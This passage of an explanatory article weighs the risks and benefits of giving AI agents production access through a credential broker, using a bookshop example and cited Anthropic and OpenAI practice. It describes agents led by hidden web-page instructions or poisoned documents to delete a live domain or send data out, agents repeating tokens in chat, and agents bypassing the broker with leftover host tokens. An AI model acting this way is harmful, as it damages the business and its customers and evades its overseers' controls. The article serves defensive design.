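Neither research paper reports an attempt to break its system. Vyskočil and colleagues exclude attacks that escape from the container or start on the host. Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn with four other platforms on seven features and find that only Agyn has all seven, but they chose the features themselves. They also conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. That conclusion is too strong, because no attack test of the design has been published and they acknowledge that its permission checks still need wider coverage.

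### What an agent can do without the key

An agent that can't copy a credential can still misuse the access the broker grants. Suppose Ann adds `domainRemove` to the bookshop's policy so that her agent can remove old promotions. The pattern `*.example.com` also matches `www.example.com`, the shop's main address. The broker would allow the agent to remove that address, because the agent, the destination and the action all pass its checks. If the agent does so by mistake, or because of a hidden instruction in a web page, customers can no longer open the site.

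A more exact policy would help here. It could exclude `www.example.com` or let the agent remove only domains it added itself. The broker could also limit the agent to three changes an hour and send anything unusual to Ann's phone for approval. But each rule covers only what its author foresaw. If the bookshop wants the agent to decide which promotions are out of date, the broker can't check whether the agent's decisions are correct.

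The same limitation applies to ssh-agent, which keeps the private key hidden but can't stop a coding agent that has logged in from deleting files.

Read-only requests carry a risk too, because the agent may repeat the customer data it receives in a chat, as NVIDIA's test agents did with their tokens. The broker's log may then be of little help to an investigator. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned document leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

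The broker offers no protection if the agent can bypass it, for example by using an old host token left in a project folder, unless the firewall blocks direct connections to the host. Like a vault, the broker is a valuable target. The bookshop should give it the narrowest token that each service offers, so that a flaw in the broker's own checks doesn't expose everything.

### The argument for production access

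Anthropic makes the strongest case for giving agents powerful access, because it reports doing so itself. It writes that in mid-2025 it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. By May 2026, it called that level of access routine and said it made its developers more productive. It argues that a company that withholds access gives up more each year, as agents learn to do work that once needed a person or a whole team.

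OpenAI also uses agents to investigate performance alerts, a job they could hardly do without seeing production data. When an alert fires, an agent investigates the slowdown and proposes a fix. An engineer reviews the fix, and after deployment another agent checks whether performance has recovered. Engineers previously copied alerts into Codex and pasted its findings into Slack. OpenAI says that in just over three months the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600, roughly a third.

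Strict bans may also be impractical. The consultancy Thoughtworks restricts OpenClaw on the computers it manages, but its *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* doubts that it can keep this up if such agents are as productive as their supporters claim. Employees who feel held back may well run an agent on a private machine with copied passwords, which would be worse than a supervised connection. Vyskočil and colleagues add that having a person approve every step removes most of an agent's usefulness, since it can no longer run a test, read the error and correct itself on its own. They want agents to work freely inside a container that holds nothing valuable.

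Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards reduce the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with every new permission. If training makes a harmful action ten times rarer while new access makes its worst result a hundred times more damaging, the expected damage still rises tenfold. Anthropic therefore wants limits in the agent's environment to cap the damage, and it supports wide use only as long as the products can be made safe. It held back its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great.

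Anthropic's own figures on prompt injection show why a cap is needed. On a public benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. Someone outside the company could make that many attempts by filing bug reports over a week.

Anthropic's statement also covers only an internal service, whose failure would disrupt employees before customers, and Anthropic gives no figure for the gain in productivity. The company's October plan for stronger isolation of its internal agents suggests that its earlier limits were too loose.

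The agents in OpenAI's performance system read live production measurements and write proposals, and an engineer reviews each fix. Anthropic also separates reading from writing, saying that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production. Companies can therefore get much of the benefit of agents without giving them any credential that can change a live system.

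The disagreement is about the remaining tasks, where waiting for a person is expensive. If the bookshop's site hangs at 3 a.m., an agent allowed to restart it through a broker could prevent five hours of lost orders, and an unnecessary restart would take the site offline for about a minute. Deleting a database volume is hardly ever urgent, and a mistake could destroy all the shop's records.
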